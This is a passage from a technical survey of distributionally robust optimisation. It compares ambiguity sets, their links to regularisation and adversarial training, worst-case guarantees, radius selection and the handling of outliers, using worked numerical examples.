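Penalising the size of the coefficients is a routine way to prevent overfitting, and in some regression and classification models it is equivalent to DRO, with the radius of the ambiguity set as the weight of the penalty. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) derived this equivalence for several regression losses in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) proved the corresponding result for two classification methods, logistic regression and support vector machines, in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*.

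Squared loss needs order 2. With labels still fixed, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy obtained

$$\max_{W_2(Q, \widehat{P}_n) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \left( \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \theta^\top x_i)^2} + \rho\, \|\theta\|_* \right)^2$$

If $d$ is the largest change in any single input variable, $\|\theta\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Minimising the expression is then the square-root lasso, a regression method that tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. Under this distance, changing every variable by some amount counts the same as changing just one by that amount, so the adversary can change them all, and the resulting prediction errors add up over all the variables the model uses.

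Robust optimisation had already produced a similar penalty without using distributions. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2020) describes a 2009 result by Xu and colleagues in which an adversary may disturb each input variable by a limited total amount across the data set.

The equivalences can fail when inputs have a limited range, as pixel values do. The adversary may then be unable to move data points far enough, so the penalty can overstate the worst-case risk. For neural networks and other nonlinear models, a penalty based on the Lipschitz constant of the whole loss generally gives only an upper bound on that risk.

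Fixed labels are an odd assumption for regression. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that fixing them implies every future outcome already appears in the training data. If outcomes can move as well, $\|\theta\|_*$ is replaced by the dual norm of the longer vector $(\theta, -1)$.

### A line through two groups

A linear version of the running example shows what the penalty can do to a small group. Give the eight members of group A the input $x = 0$ and the outcome $y = 0$, and give the two members of group B the input $x = 1$ and the outcome $y = 4$. The model predicts $\theta x$, so $\theta$ is the slope of a line through the origin, and the loss is the absolute error. Group A's loss is zero whatever the slope, and group B's is $|4 - \theta|$. With order 1 and fixed labels, DRO minimises

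$$0.2\,|4 - \theta| + \rho\,|\theta|$$

Between 0 and 4, each extra unit of slope lowers the first term by 0.2 and raises the second by $\rho$. If the radius $\rho$ is below 0.2, the best slope is therefore 4, and the line passes through all ten points. If $\rho$ is above 0.2, the best slope is 0, so the model predicts 0 for everyone and each member of group B has a loss of 4.

More robustness in this sense means giving up on fitting group B, the opposite of what CVaR does. CVaR at 20 per cent equals group B's own loss, $|4 - \theta|$, so it is lowest at a slope of 4.

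The difference comes from what each adversary can change. With fixed labels, a fifth of the outcomes equal 4 under every distribution in the Wasserstein ball, so group B can never become more common. The adversary can, however, move members of group A. A radius of 0.2 lets it move two of them to $x = 1$, where outcomes of 0 and 4 are then equally common and every slope from 0 to 4 has the same loss. A larger radius favours a slope of 0. The threshold equals group B's share of the data, so a group with 5 per cent of the data at the same input would lose its fit at a radius of only 0.05.

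Even with the labels fixed, the adversary is not limited to covariate shift. The two moved points keep their outcome of 0 at an input where every training outcome is 4, so the relation between input and outcome has changed.

If outcomes can move too, and a unit move in an outcome counts the same as a unit move in an input, the penalty becomes $\rho \max(|\theta|, 1)$, and above the threshold the slope stays at 1. When the slope is below 1, the adversary increases the loss more by moving outcomes than by moving inputs, so a flatter line gives no further protection.

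Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal on choosing a portfolio using a Wasserstein ball around past returns. As the ball's radius grows without limit, the best portfolio divides the money equally among all available assets, so past returns no longer affect the decision.

### Adversarial training

As the order $p$ rises, the longest moves increasingly dominate the cost, and in the limit only the longest one counts. Under this distance of order infinity, the adversary may move every data point by up to $\rho$, but none further. The worst-case risk is

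$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{d(z, z_i) \le \rho} \; \ell(\theta, z)$$

This is the objective of adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to withstand small changes to its inputs, such as changes to an image too slight for a person to notice. In the linear example, this objective is the same as the one for order 1, so adversarial training also drops group B once the radius passes 0.2.

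For a neural network, finding the worst point even in a small neighbourhood can be hard. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoided much of the difficulty by fixing $\lambda$, the penalty weight for moving points, instead of the radius. If the loss is smooth and $\lambda$ is large enough, the loss minus the penalty has a single peak, as it did for the ten outcomes at any $\lambda$ above 1. Gradient ascent can find this peak for each training point, and an ordinary training step then updates the network using the moved points. But a large $\lambda$ corresponds to a small radius, so the guarantee covers only modest changes.

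In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) cite 2020 experiments by Rice and colleagues in which adversarial training resisted noisy inputs but left a wider gap than ERM between performance on training data and on new data. They argue that Wasserstein sets guard against noise of limited average size but are inefficient against sampling error. For example, small changes to each of the clinic's files would not correct an accidental shortage of elderly patients. Their method combines a KL set with a transport-based one and also covers a fraction of wholly corrupt data.

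### Sinkhorn and kernel sets

A worst distribution on at most $n + 1$ points is convenient to compute but rarely resembles anything that would occur in practice. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) adds an entropy term to the transport cost, which penalises sending all of a point's probability to one destination. The dual form replaces the search for the single best destination with a smooth average that gives exponentially more weight to destinations where the loss is high. The worst distribution spreads out around the data, and the method can handle a broader class of losses than the ordinary Wasserstein version.

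Training through this dual form gives the worst-case distribution only indirectly, and its theory often requires a bounded loss. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) gives algorithms that produce the robust model together with samples from its worst-case distribution, which can serve as scenarios for stress tests.

Kernel sets compare distributions through averages. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two data points are, and it defines a space $\mathcal{H}$ of functions with a norm that is larger for less smooth functions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap between the averages of any such function under the two distributions:

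$$\text{MMD}(Q, \widehat{P}_n) = \max_{\|f\|_{\mathcal{H}} \le 1} \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[f(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\widehat{P}_n}[f(z)] \big\}$$

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 has the same form, but uses functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1 instead of functions from $\mathcal{H}$. An advantage of MMD is that the distance between a sample of $m$ points and its source distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, as *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems* (2023) notes.

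If the loss, as a function of the data point, belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, the definition implies that its worst-case expectation exceeds its training average by at most $\rho$ times its norm. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (Staib and Jegelka, 2019) shows that DRO with an MMD ball is roughly equivalent to adding this norm as a penalty. The equivalence is only rough because the most damaging change to the distribution might require negative probabilities.

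*Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhu and Diehl, 2020) treats a wider family of kernel-based sets. The dual problem is to find a function built from $\mathcal{H}$ that lies above the loss everywhere and minimises a combination of its average and norm.

### Sets that fix only moments

Moment sets use no distance between distributions at all. They contain every distribution whose mean and covariances are close to given values. In the version by Delage and Ye, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the sample mean and covariance matrix, and a distribution $Q$ belongs to the set if

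$$(\mathbb{E}_Q[z] - \hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\mathbb{E}_Q[z] - \hat\mu) \le \delta_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(z - \hat\mu)(z - \hat\mu)^\top\big] \preceq \delta_2 \hat\Sigma$$

The first condition keeps the mean inside an ellipsoid around the sample mean. The second limits the spread around the sample mean in every direction to $\delta_2$ times the sample variance. Many problems with such sets reduce to semidefinite programmes, which are convex problems with matrices among the unknowns and can be solved efficiently. Conditions on third or higher moments generally make the problem intractable, according to Kuhn and colleagues.

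More data can bring $\delta_1$ down to 0 and $\delta_2$ down to 1, but the set will still contain every distribution with the correct mean and a variance no greater than the correct one. The ten outcomes have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.6. A coin toss between $-0.8$ and 2.4 has the same mean and standard deviation, as does a distribution that yields 0.8 in 99 per cent of cases and otherwise either $-15.2$ or 16.8 with equal probability. A million more records with the same proportions of 0s and 4s would not exclude either distribution from the set.

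How much this matters depends on the loss. Expected squared loss depends only on the mean and variance, so the moment set with $\delta_1 = 0$ and $\delta_2 = 1$ gives the ERM prediction of 0.8.

Under absolute loss, ERM predicts the median, which is 0, and its average loss is 0.8. For the moment set, the expected absolute error is never more than the square root of the expected squared error, and some distribution in the set makes them equal. The worst-case risk is therefore

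$$\sqrt{1.6^2 + (0.8 - \theta)^2}$$

This is lowest at $\theta = 0.8$, where the worst distribution is the coin toss. On the actual outcomes, that prediction has an average absolute loss of 1.28. The extra 0.48 comes from guarding against shapes that the data have already ruled out, and it remains however many records arrive. A Wasserstein or f-divergence ball can avoid this, because its radius can shrink to zero as data accumulate.

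The same problem arises in inventory management. Gao and Kleywegt report that the order quantity in Scarf's method is optimised against a demand distribution with only two values, and performs poorly under more likely distributions. One remedy is to allow only single-peaked distributions, which excludes such two-point cases.

The table sets these options beside the reweighting sets.

| Ambiguity set | What it contains | What it misses | How to compute it |
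|---|---|---|---|
| KL, chi-squared, CVaR | New weights on the observed points | Any value absent from the training data | Sort the losses or search for a threshold |
| Wasserstein, order 1 or 2 | Whatever a limited average movement can produce | Large changes in the shares of distant groups, and any change in the shares of fixed labels | Norm penalty for linear models, otherwise a separate search from each point |
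| Wasserstein, order infinity | Data with every point moved by at most the radius | A few large changes, and new proportions of well-separated groups | Adversarial training |
| Sinkhorn | Spread-out distributions near the data | Distributions concentrated on a few points | Random sampling and gradient steps |
| Kernel (MMD) | Distributions with similar averages for smooth functions | Larger changes in those averages | Approximate norm penalty, or a search for a function above the loss |
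| Moment | Every shape with about the right mean and limited spread | Distributions with a clearly different mean or a wider spread | Semidefinite programme |

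## What a worst-case guarantee says, what it costs and how the radius is set

All of these ambiguity sets come with the same guarantee. If the deployment distribution $P_{\text{test}}$ belongs to the set $\mathcal{U}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{test}}}[\ell(\theta, z)] \;\le\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, z)]$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side is the largest expected loss over the set and the left-hand side is the expected loss for one member of it. Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that the set contains $P_{\text{test}}$ while keeping it small enough for the limit to be useful.

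### A lower ceiling on the loss

The inequality holds for every model, including one trained by ERM. DRO picks the model that minimises its right-hand side. The guarantee concerns an average, so individual cases can be far worse, and it covers only the loss function used in training. It also requires the true maximum, but for a neural network, gradient ascent may miss the worst distribution, which makes the computed limit too low.

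For the ten outcomes, a chi-squared ball of radius $1/8$ contains every share of group B from 0 to 40 per cent. Over this ball, DRO predicts 1.6, which has a worst-case risk of 3.84, compared with 4.48 for the ERM prediction of 0.8. The table gives the losses that each prediction would have in deployment.

| Group B's share in deployment | Loss of ERM (0.8) | Loss of DRO (1.6) | Lowest possible loss |
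|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.60 | 2.88 | 1.44 |
| 20 per cent | 2.56 | 3.20 | 2.56 |
| 30 per cent | 3.52 | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| 40 per cent | 4.48 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| 50 per cent | 5.44 | 4.16 | 4.00 |

Inside the ball, neither prediction's loss exceeds its limit. DRO has the lower limit, but its actual loss can still be higher than ERM's, as it is whenever group B's share is below 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, the deployment distribution is outside the ball and DRO's loss exceeds its limit of 3.84, although it is still well below ERM's loss.

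### Three promises

Papers on DRO use the word "guarantee" for promises that differ in what they protect against.

Some guarantees cover only sampling error, where deployment data come from the same distribution as the training data. With high probability over the draw of the sample, no model's true expected loss exceeds its worst-case risk. The radius can then shrink as data accumulate. With a chi-squared radius of $\rho/n$, the small-radius formula adds a penalty of $\sqrt{2\rho}\, s/\sqrt{n}$ to the average loss. Since $s/\sqrt{n}$ is the standard error of that average, $\rho = 1.92$ adds 1.96 standard errors, which is the margin of a 95 per cent confidence interval for one fixed model.

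Other results concern the worst case in a set of fixed size. Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius constant as the sample grows, because collecting more training data does not bring the future distribution closer to the training distribution. They guarantee that the trained model's worst-case risk over a ball around the true training distribution is close to the lowest achievable.

A user usually cares about having a low excess loss in one particular deployment environment. Excess loss is the model's loss there minus the loss of the best model for that environment. Neither of the other guarantees implies that it will be low. When group B's share is 10 per cent, for example, the DRO prediction stays within its limit but has twice the lowest possible loss.

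Even without shift, a model can do about as well on new data as the training data suggested and still predict badly. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish excess loss, which statisticians mostly study, from "out-of-sample disappointment", the amount by which the loss on new data exceeds what the training data suggested. If the clinic decided in advance to predict 30 days for every patient, the disappointment on new patients would be small, because nothing was fitted to the old ones, but the excess loss could be very large.

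### The radius that contains the true distribution

The most direct protection against sampling error is a ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. KL and chi-squared balls cannot do this for continuous data, since they contain only reweightings of the sample. A Wasserstein ball can. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, traces the first such guarantee to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who needed a radius of order

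$$n^{-1/\max(2,\,d)}$$

where $d$ is the number of variables in a data point. Leaving constants aside, 10,000 records with ten variables give a radius of about 0.4, whereas a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ would be 0.01. Halving the larger radius takes $2^{10} = 1024$ times as much data, or about ten million records. Halving the smaller one takes four times as much.

This happens because 10,000 records leave a ten-dimensional space mostly empty. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a cube with sides of length 1, and let the distance between two points be the largest difference in any one variable. The points within distance $t$ of a given record fill a volume of at most $(2t)^{10}$, so the points within $t$ of any record fill at most $10{,}000 \times (2t)^{10}$. At $t = 0.186$ this is one half. At least half of the probability is therefore more than 0.186 from every record, and the Wasserstein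 distance between the sample and the true distribution is at least 0.09 for every sample of this size.

### Smaller balls that still protect against sampling error

The guarantee holds if each model's worst-case risk over the ball exceeds its true loss. This can happen even when the ball does not contain the true distribution, because another distribution in the ball can produce a high enough risk. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that the smallest radius that preserves the guarantee often shrinks much faster than the classical radius.

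A linear model's loss depends on the inputs only through the single number $\theta^\top x$, so the gaps in a ten-dimensional sample matter much less. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used this structure to prove a finite-sample guarantee with a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy require only that the ball contain some distribution under which the truly best parameters are optimal, even if that distribution is not the true one. Suppose the true mean outcome in the running example is 1, while the sample mean is 0.8. Adding 0.2 to all ten outcomes gives a distribution with the right mean, so a radius of 0.2 is enough, whatever shape the true distribution has. The required radius is the error of the sample mean, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any fixed dimension. Choosing the radius this way gives a confidence region for the best parameters,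 but the proof holds only as the sample size grows to infinity with the number of variables fixed.

Gao proved a guarantee for finite samples and general losses. The data must have light tails, roughly like those of a normal distribution, and the loss must change smoothly or at a limited rate as a data point moves. The true loss is then at most the worst-case risk plus a remainder of order $1/n$, again up to logarithms. Dimension can still have a milder effect. For a smooth family of models with $d$ parameters, the general argument gives a radius of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is about 0.03 for ten parameters and 10,000 records.

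Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the remainder and allowed the radius to stay fixed, so that the same ball can also cover some shift. If sampling error uses up $\rho_n$, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$, a ball of radius $\rho$ protects against every distribution within

$$\sqrt{\rho\,(\rho - \rho_n)}$$

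of the true one. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $\rho_n = 0.01$, this is about 0.095, so sampling error takes away little of the protection. Under the classical argument, a radius of 0.1 would be too small to cover even the sampling error in the ten-variable example.

Their proof assumes that the data lie in a bounded region and that the losses are smooth. Every model's loss must also vary with the data, which for squared loss rules out a model that predicts every outcome perfectly. The radius must stay well below the critical value at which, for some model, the adversary can move all the data to the points with the highest possible loss. In the running example, if outcomes must lie between $-1$ and 5 and the model predicts 2, an order-2 radius of 1 lets the adversary move every 0 to $-1$ and every 4 to 5. The worst-case risk is then 9, the largest loss possible, and no longer depends on the data.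 In *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, Le and Malick (2024) extended the exact guarantees to arbitrary transport costs and to neural networks whose activation functions have kinks.

The trained model's behaviour also depends on whether the radius shrinks faster or slower than $n^{-1/2}$. Kuhn and colleagues describe results by Blanchet and Shapiro in which DRO behaves like ERM in large samples if the radius shrinks faster than this. At exactly this rate, DRO adds a bias about as large as the sampling noise. If the radius shrinks more slowly, as the classical radius does, the bias dominates and the model is much more cautious than sampling error warrants.

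### Why rare losses need more data

A fixed f-divergence ball has a different statistical cost. Duchi and Namkoong studied bounded losses and the Cressie-Read divergences with power $k$, where a smaller $k$ means a larger ball. They showed that the trained model's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest achievable by at most an amount of order

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}$$

up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that no method can achieve a better rate against the hardest distributions, which is what it means for a rate to be minimax optimal. For chi-squared, with $k = 2$, the rate is the usual $n^{-1/2}$, and halving the error takes four times as much data. At $k = 1.5$ it takes eight times as much, and at $k = 1.25$ it takes 32 times as much.

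The hard cases involve rare, large losses. Suppose a model has zero loss except in one case out of 10,000, where its loss is 1. Its average loss is 0.0001. At a radius of 0.5, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad case to about 1 per cent under chi-squared and 2.6 per cent under $k = 1.5$, so the worst-case risk is at least a hundred times the average loss. A sample of 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no bad case, and both the average loss and the worst-case risk computed from such a sample are zero. The error in the worst-case risk is therefore at least a hundred times the error in the average loss.

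CVaR keeps the $n^{-1/2}$ rate because it caps the weights, but it too has little data to use when the tail is small. At a level of 1 per cent, it uses only the worst 100 of 10,000 records, so the estimate is roughly as uncertain as an average over 100 records.

These rates are for the hardest distributions. Duchi and Namkoong show that in more regular problems the robust parameters converge at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

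### Loss in one deployment environment

Li, Mao and colleagues study the excess loss in a given deployment environment directly. Let $D$ be the order-1 Wasserstein distance from the training distribution to the deployment distribution, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which any model's loss can change as a data point moves. Their bound for DRO amounts to

$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; L\,(D - \rho)_+ \;+\; \Lambda_\rho \;+\; (J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}}) \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

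The first term falls as the radius grows, and vanishes once the ball contains the deployment distribution. The second term rises with the radius. It is the amount by which the worst-case risk of the model that is best on the training distribution exceeds that model's ordinary expected loss. $J_{\text{train}}$ and $J_{\text{test}}$ are the lowest achievable losses in the two environments and do not depend on the radius. The sampling error is of order $n^{-1/2}$. The proof assumes bounded data and bounded losses.

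At radius zero the first two terms reduce to $LD$, the shift term in their bound for ERM. The DRO bound explains why the radius involves a trade-off, but it does not prove that DRO beats ERM in deployment, even with a well-chosen radius. With unlimited data, ERM finds the best model for the training distribution. Deployment is at distance $D$, so that model's loss there is at most its worst-case risk over a ball of radius $D$, and its excess loss is at most $\Lambda_D + (J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}})$. The DRO bound is never lower than this, because widening the ball from $\rho$ to $D$ raises the worst case by at most $L(D - \rho)$, and for a radius beyond $D$ the penalty only grows.

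In an example from the same paper, the loss is $|1 - xz|$, where the decision $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and all training data have $z = 1$. ERM gives $x = 1$, which has zero training loss. DRO gives the same decision at every radius below 1, so it performs the same as ERM in deployment, but DRO's bound is never lower than ERM's.

Robust satisficing, a method that Li, Mao and colleagues credit to Long and colleagues in 2023, replaces the radius with a tolerable loss $\tau$. It looks for the model and the smallest number $\kappa$ such that, for every distribution $Q$,

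$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, z)] \;\le\; \tau + \kappa\, W_1(Q, \widehat{P}_n)$$

The loss may exceed $\tau$, but only in proportion to the distance from the training data. In the example above, a tolerance of 0.5 gives the decision $x = 0.5$. The loss is then 0.5 whether $z$ moves from 1 to 3 in deployment or stays at 1. ERM and DRO both have a loss of 2 if $z$ moves and zero if it stays.

In the example of the line through two groups, the DRO slope jumped from 4 to 0 as the radius passed 0.2, and the line no longer fit group B. Satisficing instead minimises the slope subject to an average loss of at most $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.2$, it gives a slope of 3, and each member of group B has a loss of 1. A user who can say how much average loss is acceptable may find $\tau$ easier to set than a radius.

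Which method does better depends on what the user knows about the shift. If the user knows only its size, DRO is in theory the better choice, because the size can serve as the radius. Li, Mao and colleagues simulated a shop that stocks two products, with demand shifting by a known amount in 500 random directions. DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. DRO's results against ERM were mixed. Under DRO, the shop ordered more of the product with the higher shortage cost, which helped a great deal when demand for that product rose and hurt somewhat when demand for the other product rose. The simulation allowed only shifts in the mean of a normal distribution, because DRO with an unrestricted order-1 Wasserstein ball makes the same decision as ERM in this problem.

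If the user knows the direction of the shift but seriously underestimates its size, satisficing has better bounds than DRO. Overestimating the size can make DRO expensive. In a simulation of ten stores facing higher demand, stock cost 5 per unit if ordered in advance and 30 in an emergency. When the assumed shift was too large, DRO ordered so much in advance that its total cost was well above ERM's.

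### When robustness costs average performance

ERM minimises average training loss by definition, so if its solution is unique and DRO gives a different model, the DRO model has a higher average training loss. With unlimited data, the same holds for average loss on the true training distribution. There is no trade-off only when one model is best for both objectives.

Duchi and Namkoong give a condition under which such a model exists. Suppose that for every threshold, one model is no more likely than any other to have a loss above it. That model has both the lowest average loss and the lowest worst-case risk for every f-divergence and radius. In linear regression this happens if the true relation is linear and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, because any error in the coefficients shifts the residuals away from zero and makes large ones more likely. With finite data, DRO may still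 estimate the coefficients less precisely than ordinary least squares.

More information can also remove the trade-off. In the running example, CVaR raised the average loss until the model had an input that separated the two groups. With that input, CVaR chose the same line as ERM.

A separate question is whether DRO can beat ERM on new data from the same distribution by reducing overfitting. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proves that in large samples it cannot. The argument is easiest to see with one parameter. ERM misses the best value by a random error $e$, which averages zero. DRO with a small radius adds a further displacement $b$. For a smooth loss, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the total error, and on average

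$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e + b)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[e^2] + b^2$$

The displacement makes the excess loss higher on average and more variable. Lam's theorem covers DRO and other modifications of ERM, such as penalties. It assumes a smooth problem, a fixed number of parameters and a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

In small samples, a displacement that depends on the data can improve the estimate by partly cancelling its error. If a fifth of all outcomes really equal 4 and the rest equal 0, the mean of ten draws has an average excess loss of 0.256. A norm penalty of the right strength would multiply that mean by $5/7$ and reduce the loss to 0.183. With 1,000 draws, the best possible shrinkage reduces the excess loss by only 0.4 per cent. The right amount of shrinkage depends on the unknown mean and variance, so in practice one has to estimate it from the same few data points. Gotoh,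 Kim and Lim (2021) look for such gains in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*; SAA, or sample average approximation, is another name for ERM.

Lam's theorem also doesn't cover high-dimensional problems. Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers to recognise 120 dog breeds from 12,000 photographs, each described by 12,000 numbers. They counted a prediction as correct if the true breed was among the top five guesses. Robust training raised overall accuracy from 28 to 38 per cent, and accuracy on the hardest breed from 3 to 17 per cent. They suspect that the overall gain came from reduced overfitting, in which case a different penalty might also have produced it.

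### Choosing a radius

For sampling error, theory gives the order of the radius but rarely a usable constant. As Gao notes, practitioners commonly choose the radius by cross-validation. They train models at several radii and keep the one with the lowest average loss on held-out data. This is sound if deployment data come from the same distribution as the held-out data.

Cross-validation uses held-out data from the same source as the training data, so it selects the radius that is best when nothing changes, which in a large sample is close to zero. That radius may be wrong under shift. In the table of group shares, radius zero is better than $1/8$ if group B's share will fall to 10 per cent, but $1/8$ is better if it will rise to 40 per cent. The training data are the same in both cases, so no procedure that uses only these data can choose correctly in both. Comparing worst-case risks across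 radii does not help either, because the worst-case risk never falls as the ball grows.

A clinic with records from several years could get the missing information by measuring how much its patients changed from one year to the next, and use that as the radius. This is difficult with many variables. In the ten-variable cube, two samples of 10,000 from the same distribution are on average at least 0.09 apart, so the clinic would measure a shift even if there had been none.

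Duchi and Namkoong suggest using variation within the data as a stand-in for future shift. One of their procedures sorts the training data by outcome, splits them into five equal groups and holds out a fifth of each. It then chooses the radius and divergence that give the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. Another procedure uses a small extra data set from a group on which the model is likely to do worse than average. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, 100 extra points from a moderately unusual group were enough to find settings that also worked well on a much rarer group that never appeared in training. Duchi and Namkoong present both procedures as heuristics and leave the right choice of radius open.

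Sorting by outcome also assumes that the unusual outcomes are real. In the running example, it would put the two 4s in their own group, and a prediction of 2 would minimise the loss on the worst group. If the 4s are typing errors, the procedure picks a large radius because of them.

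## Outliers in deployment and outliers in training

Papers on DRO use "outlier" for both a typing error in a clinic's training data and an unusual case that arrives after the model is deployed. The difference matters because preparing for unusual cases means giving more weight to large losses, and when the training data contain typing errors, the largest losses often come from those errors.

### Strange cases in deployment

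Suppose the training data are clean, but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases in deployment may be anything at all:

$$P_{\text{test}} = (1-\varepsilon)P_0 + \varepsilon R$$

This is Huber's formula with the contamination moved from training to deployment. Since $R$ is arbitrary, it can put all its probability where the loss is highest. The worst-case risk is therefore a weighted sum of the average loss and the highest possible loss.

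*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) compares this set with two related ones. In the first, the adversary can only delete a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, so it deletes the cases with the lowest losses. The weights on the rest rise by a factor of at most $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is the cap for CVaR at level $1-\varepsilon$. The second, a total variation ball of radius $\varepsilon$, allows both deletion and addition, so the adversary can replace the cases with the lowest losses with the worst possible case.

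The last column of the table shows the results of these formulas for the ten outcomes at $\theta = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, assuming outcomes must lie between $-1$ and 5.

| What the adversary does | Worst-case risk | Ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Adds arbitrary cases | $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \varepsilon \sup \ell$ | 4.07 |
| Deletes cases | $\text{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}$ | 2.77 |
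| Replaces cases (total variation) | $(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon} + \varepsilon \sup \ell$ | 4.26 |

If outcomes can take any value, squared loss has no upper limit, and adding or replacing even a tiny fraction of cases gives every model an infinite worst-case risk. The objective then cannot rank the models. Choosing a generous limit on outcomes by hand does not help much, because the answer depends heavily on that limit. With outcomes between $-1$ and 5 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best prediction against added cases is 1.22. Raising the upper limit to 100 moves it to 10.72 on the same data.

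Chen and colleagues estimate the limit from the data instead. They use part of the sample to define a score for how unusual a point is, such as its distance from the mean relative to the spread. The other $m$ points serve to choose a cut-off, and the "bulk" is the region of all points that score below it. The aim is for the bulk to hold at least $1-\gamma$ of the training distribution's probability, with confidence $1-\delta$. With that confidence, the share of the $m$ points below any cut-off is within

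$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the true probability. It is therefore enough to take the smallest cut-off with a share of at least $1-\gamma+r$ below it. For 95 per cent of the probability at 95 per cent confidence, this takes at least 738 points for the cut-off alone. If the clinic sets aside 100 of its 200 files, it can certify a bulk with at most about 86 per cent.

The adversary may then add cases only inside the bulk, so the highest loss is finite. Chen and colleagues' guarantee has a separate term for cases outside the bulk. In one version, this term is the root mean square of the loss in deployment, multiplied by the square root of an upper limit on the probability that a case falls outside. If that limit is 5 per cent, the term is 22 per cent of the root mean square, which the user can't work out from the training data. The method gives up explicit protection against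 the most extreme outliers in return for an objective that can rank models. The user can't work out $\varepsilon$ from clean training data either, and has to choose it by validation.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. One was a simulated shop with five products, where each unsold unit cost 3 and each unit of shortage cost 8. When surges in demand made up 10 or 20 per cent of the test cases, the method gave the best balance between average cost and variability. Without surges it could be too cautious, although at its best setting it stayed close to the best alternatives. An average run took 1.3 seconds, against 23.5 for a Wasserstein method designed to resist outliers.

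The second task trained linear models on house prices in eastern California and tested them on prices in the west. The new method's average error was \$107,000, compared with \$123,000 for Wasserstein DRO, \$127,000 for ERM and \$130,000 for CVaR. Its worst 2 per cent of errors averaged \$239,000, compared with \$277,000 for ERM. The new method was also trained on samples from a distribution fitted to the data, which may account for some of the gain.

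The third task was to classify online comments from the WILDS collection. Chen and colleagues added their contamination term to group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss on the group where it is highest. The accuracies are percentages.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1 | 2.2 |
| CVaR | 83.5 | 23.0 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 79.8 | 24.7 |
| Group DRO | 77.0 | 45.6 |
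| Group DRO with added contamination | 82.8 | 51.6 |

Removing the comments outside the bulk without adding the contamination term left group DRO's worst-group accuracy at 45.3 per cent, so the gain did not come from filtering. But only the shop simulation contaminated the deployment data as the theory assumes. The other two tasks involved changes in region and group proportions.

### One misrecorded outcome

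If the training data are contaminated according to Huber's model, deleting the right fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution leaves the clean one. The deletion set therefore contains the clean distribution, so CVaR at level $1-\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the clean loss. But Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas describe CVaR as the opposite of robust estimation, because its adversary deletes the points that the model fits best and keeps the outliers.

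In the running example, suppose the true outcomes are eight 0s and two 4s, but a clerk records one of the 0s as 20.

| | ERM | CVaR at 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from correct records | 0.8 | 2 |
| Prediction with the error | 2.8 | 10 |
| Average loss on the true outcomes, with the error | 6.56 | 87.2 |

For predictions between 2 and 10, the two worst points are the 20 and one of the 0s. Each gets half the weight, so CVaR moves the prediction to their midpoint, 10. This is above every true outcome and worse for both groups than the ERM prediction. Group B, which CVaR protected when the records were correct, now has a loss of 36 per case, compared with 1.44 under ERM. If the clerk had typed 200, ERM would predict 20.8 and CVaR would predict 100.

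The worst-case guarantee still holds because the true distribution is in the ambiguity set: CVaR's adversary can recover it by giving the 20 no weight and each remaining 0 slightly more. At a prediction of 10, the true loss is 87.2, which is below the worst-case risk of 100. But the set also contains distributions in which half of all outcomes are 20, which is why CVaR gives a prediction of 10.

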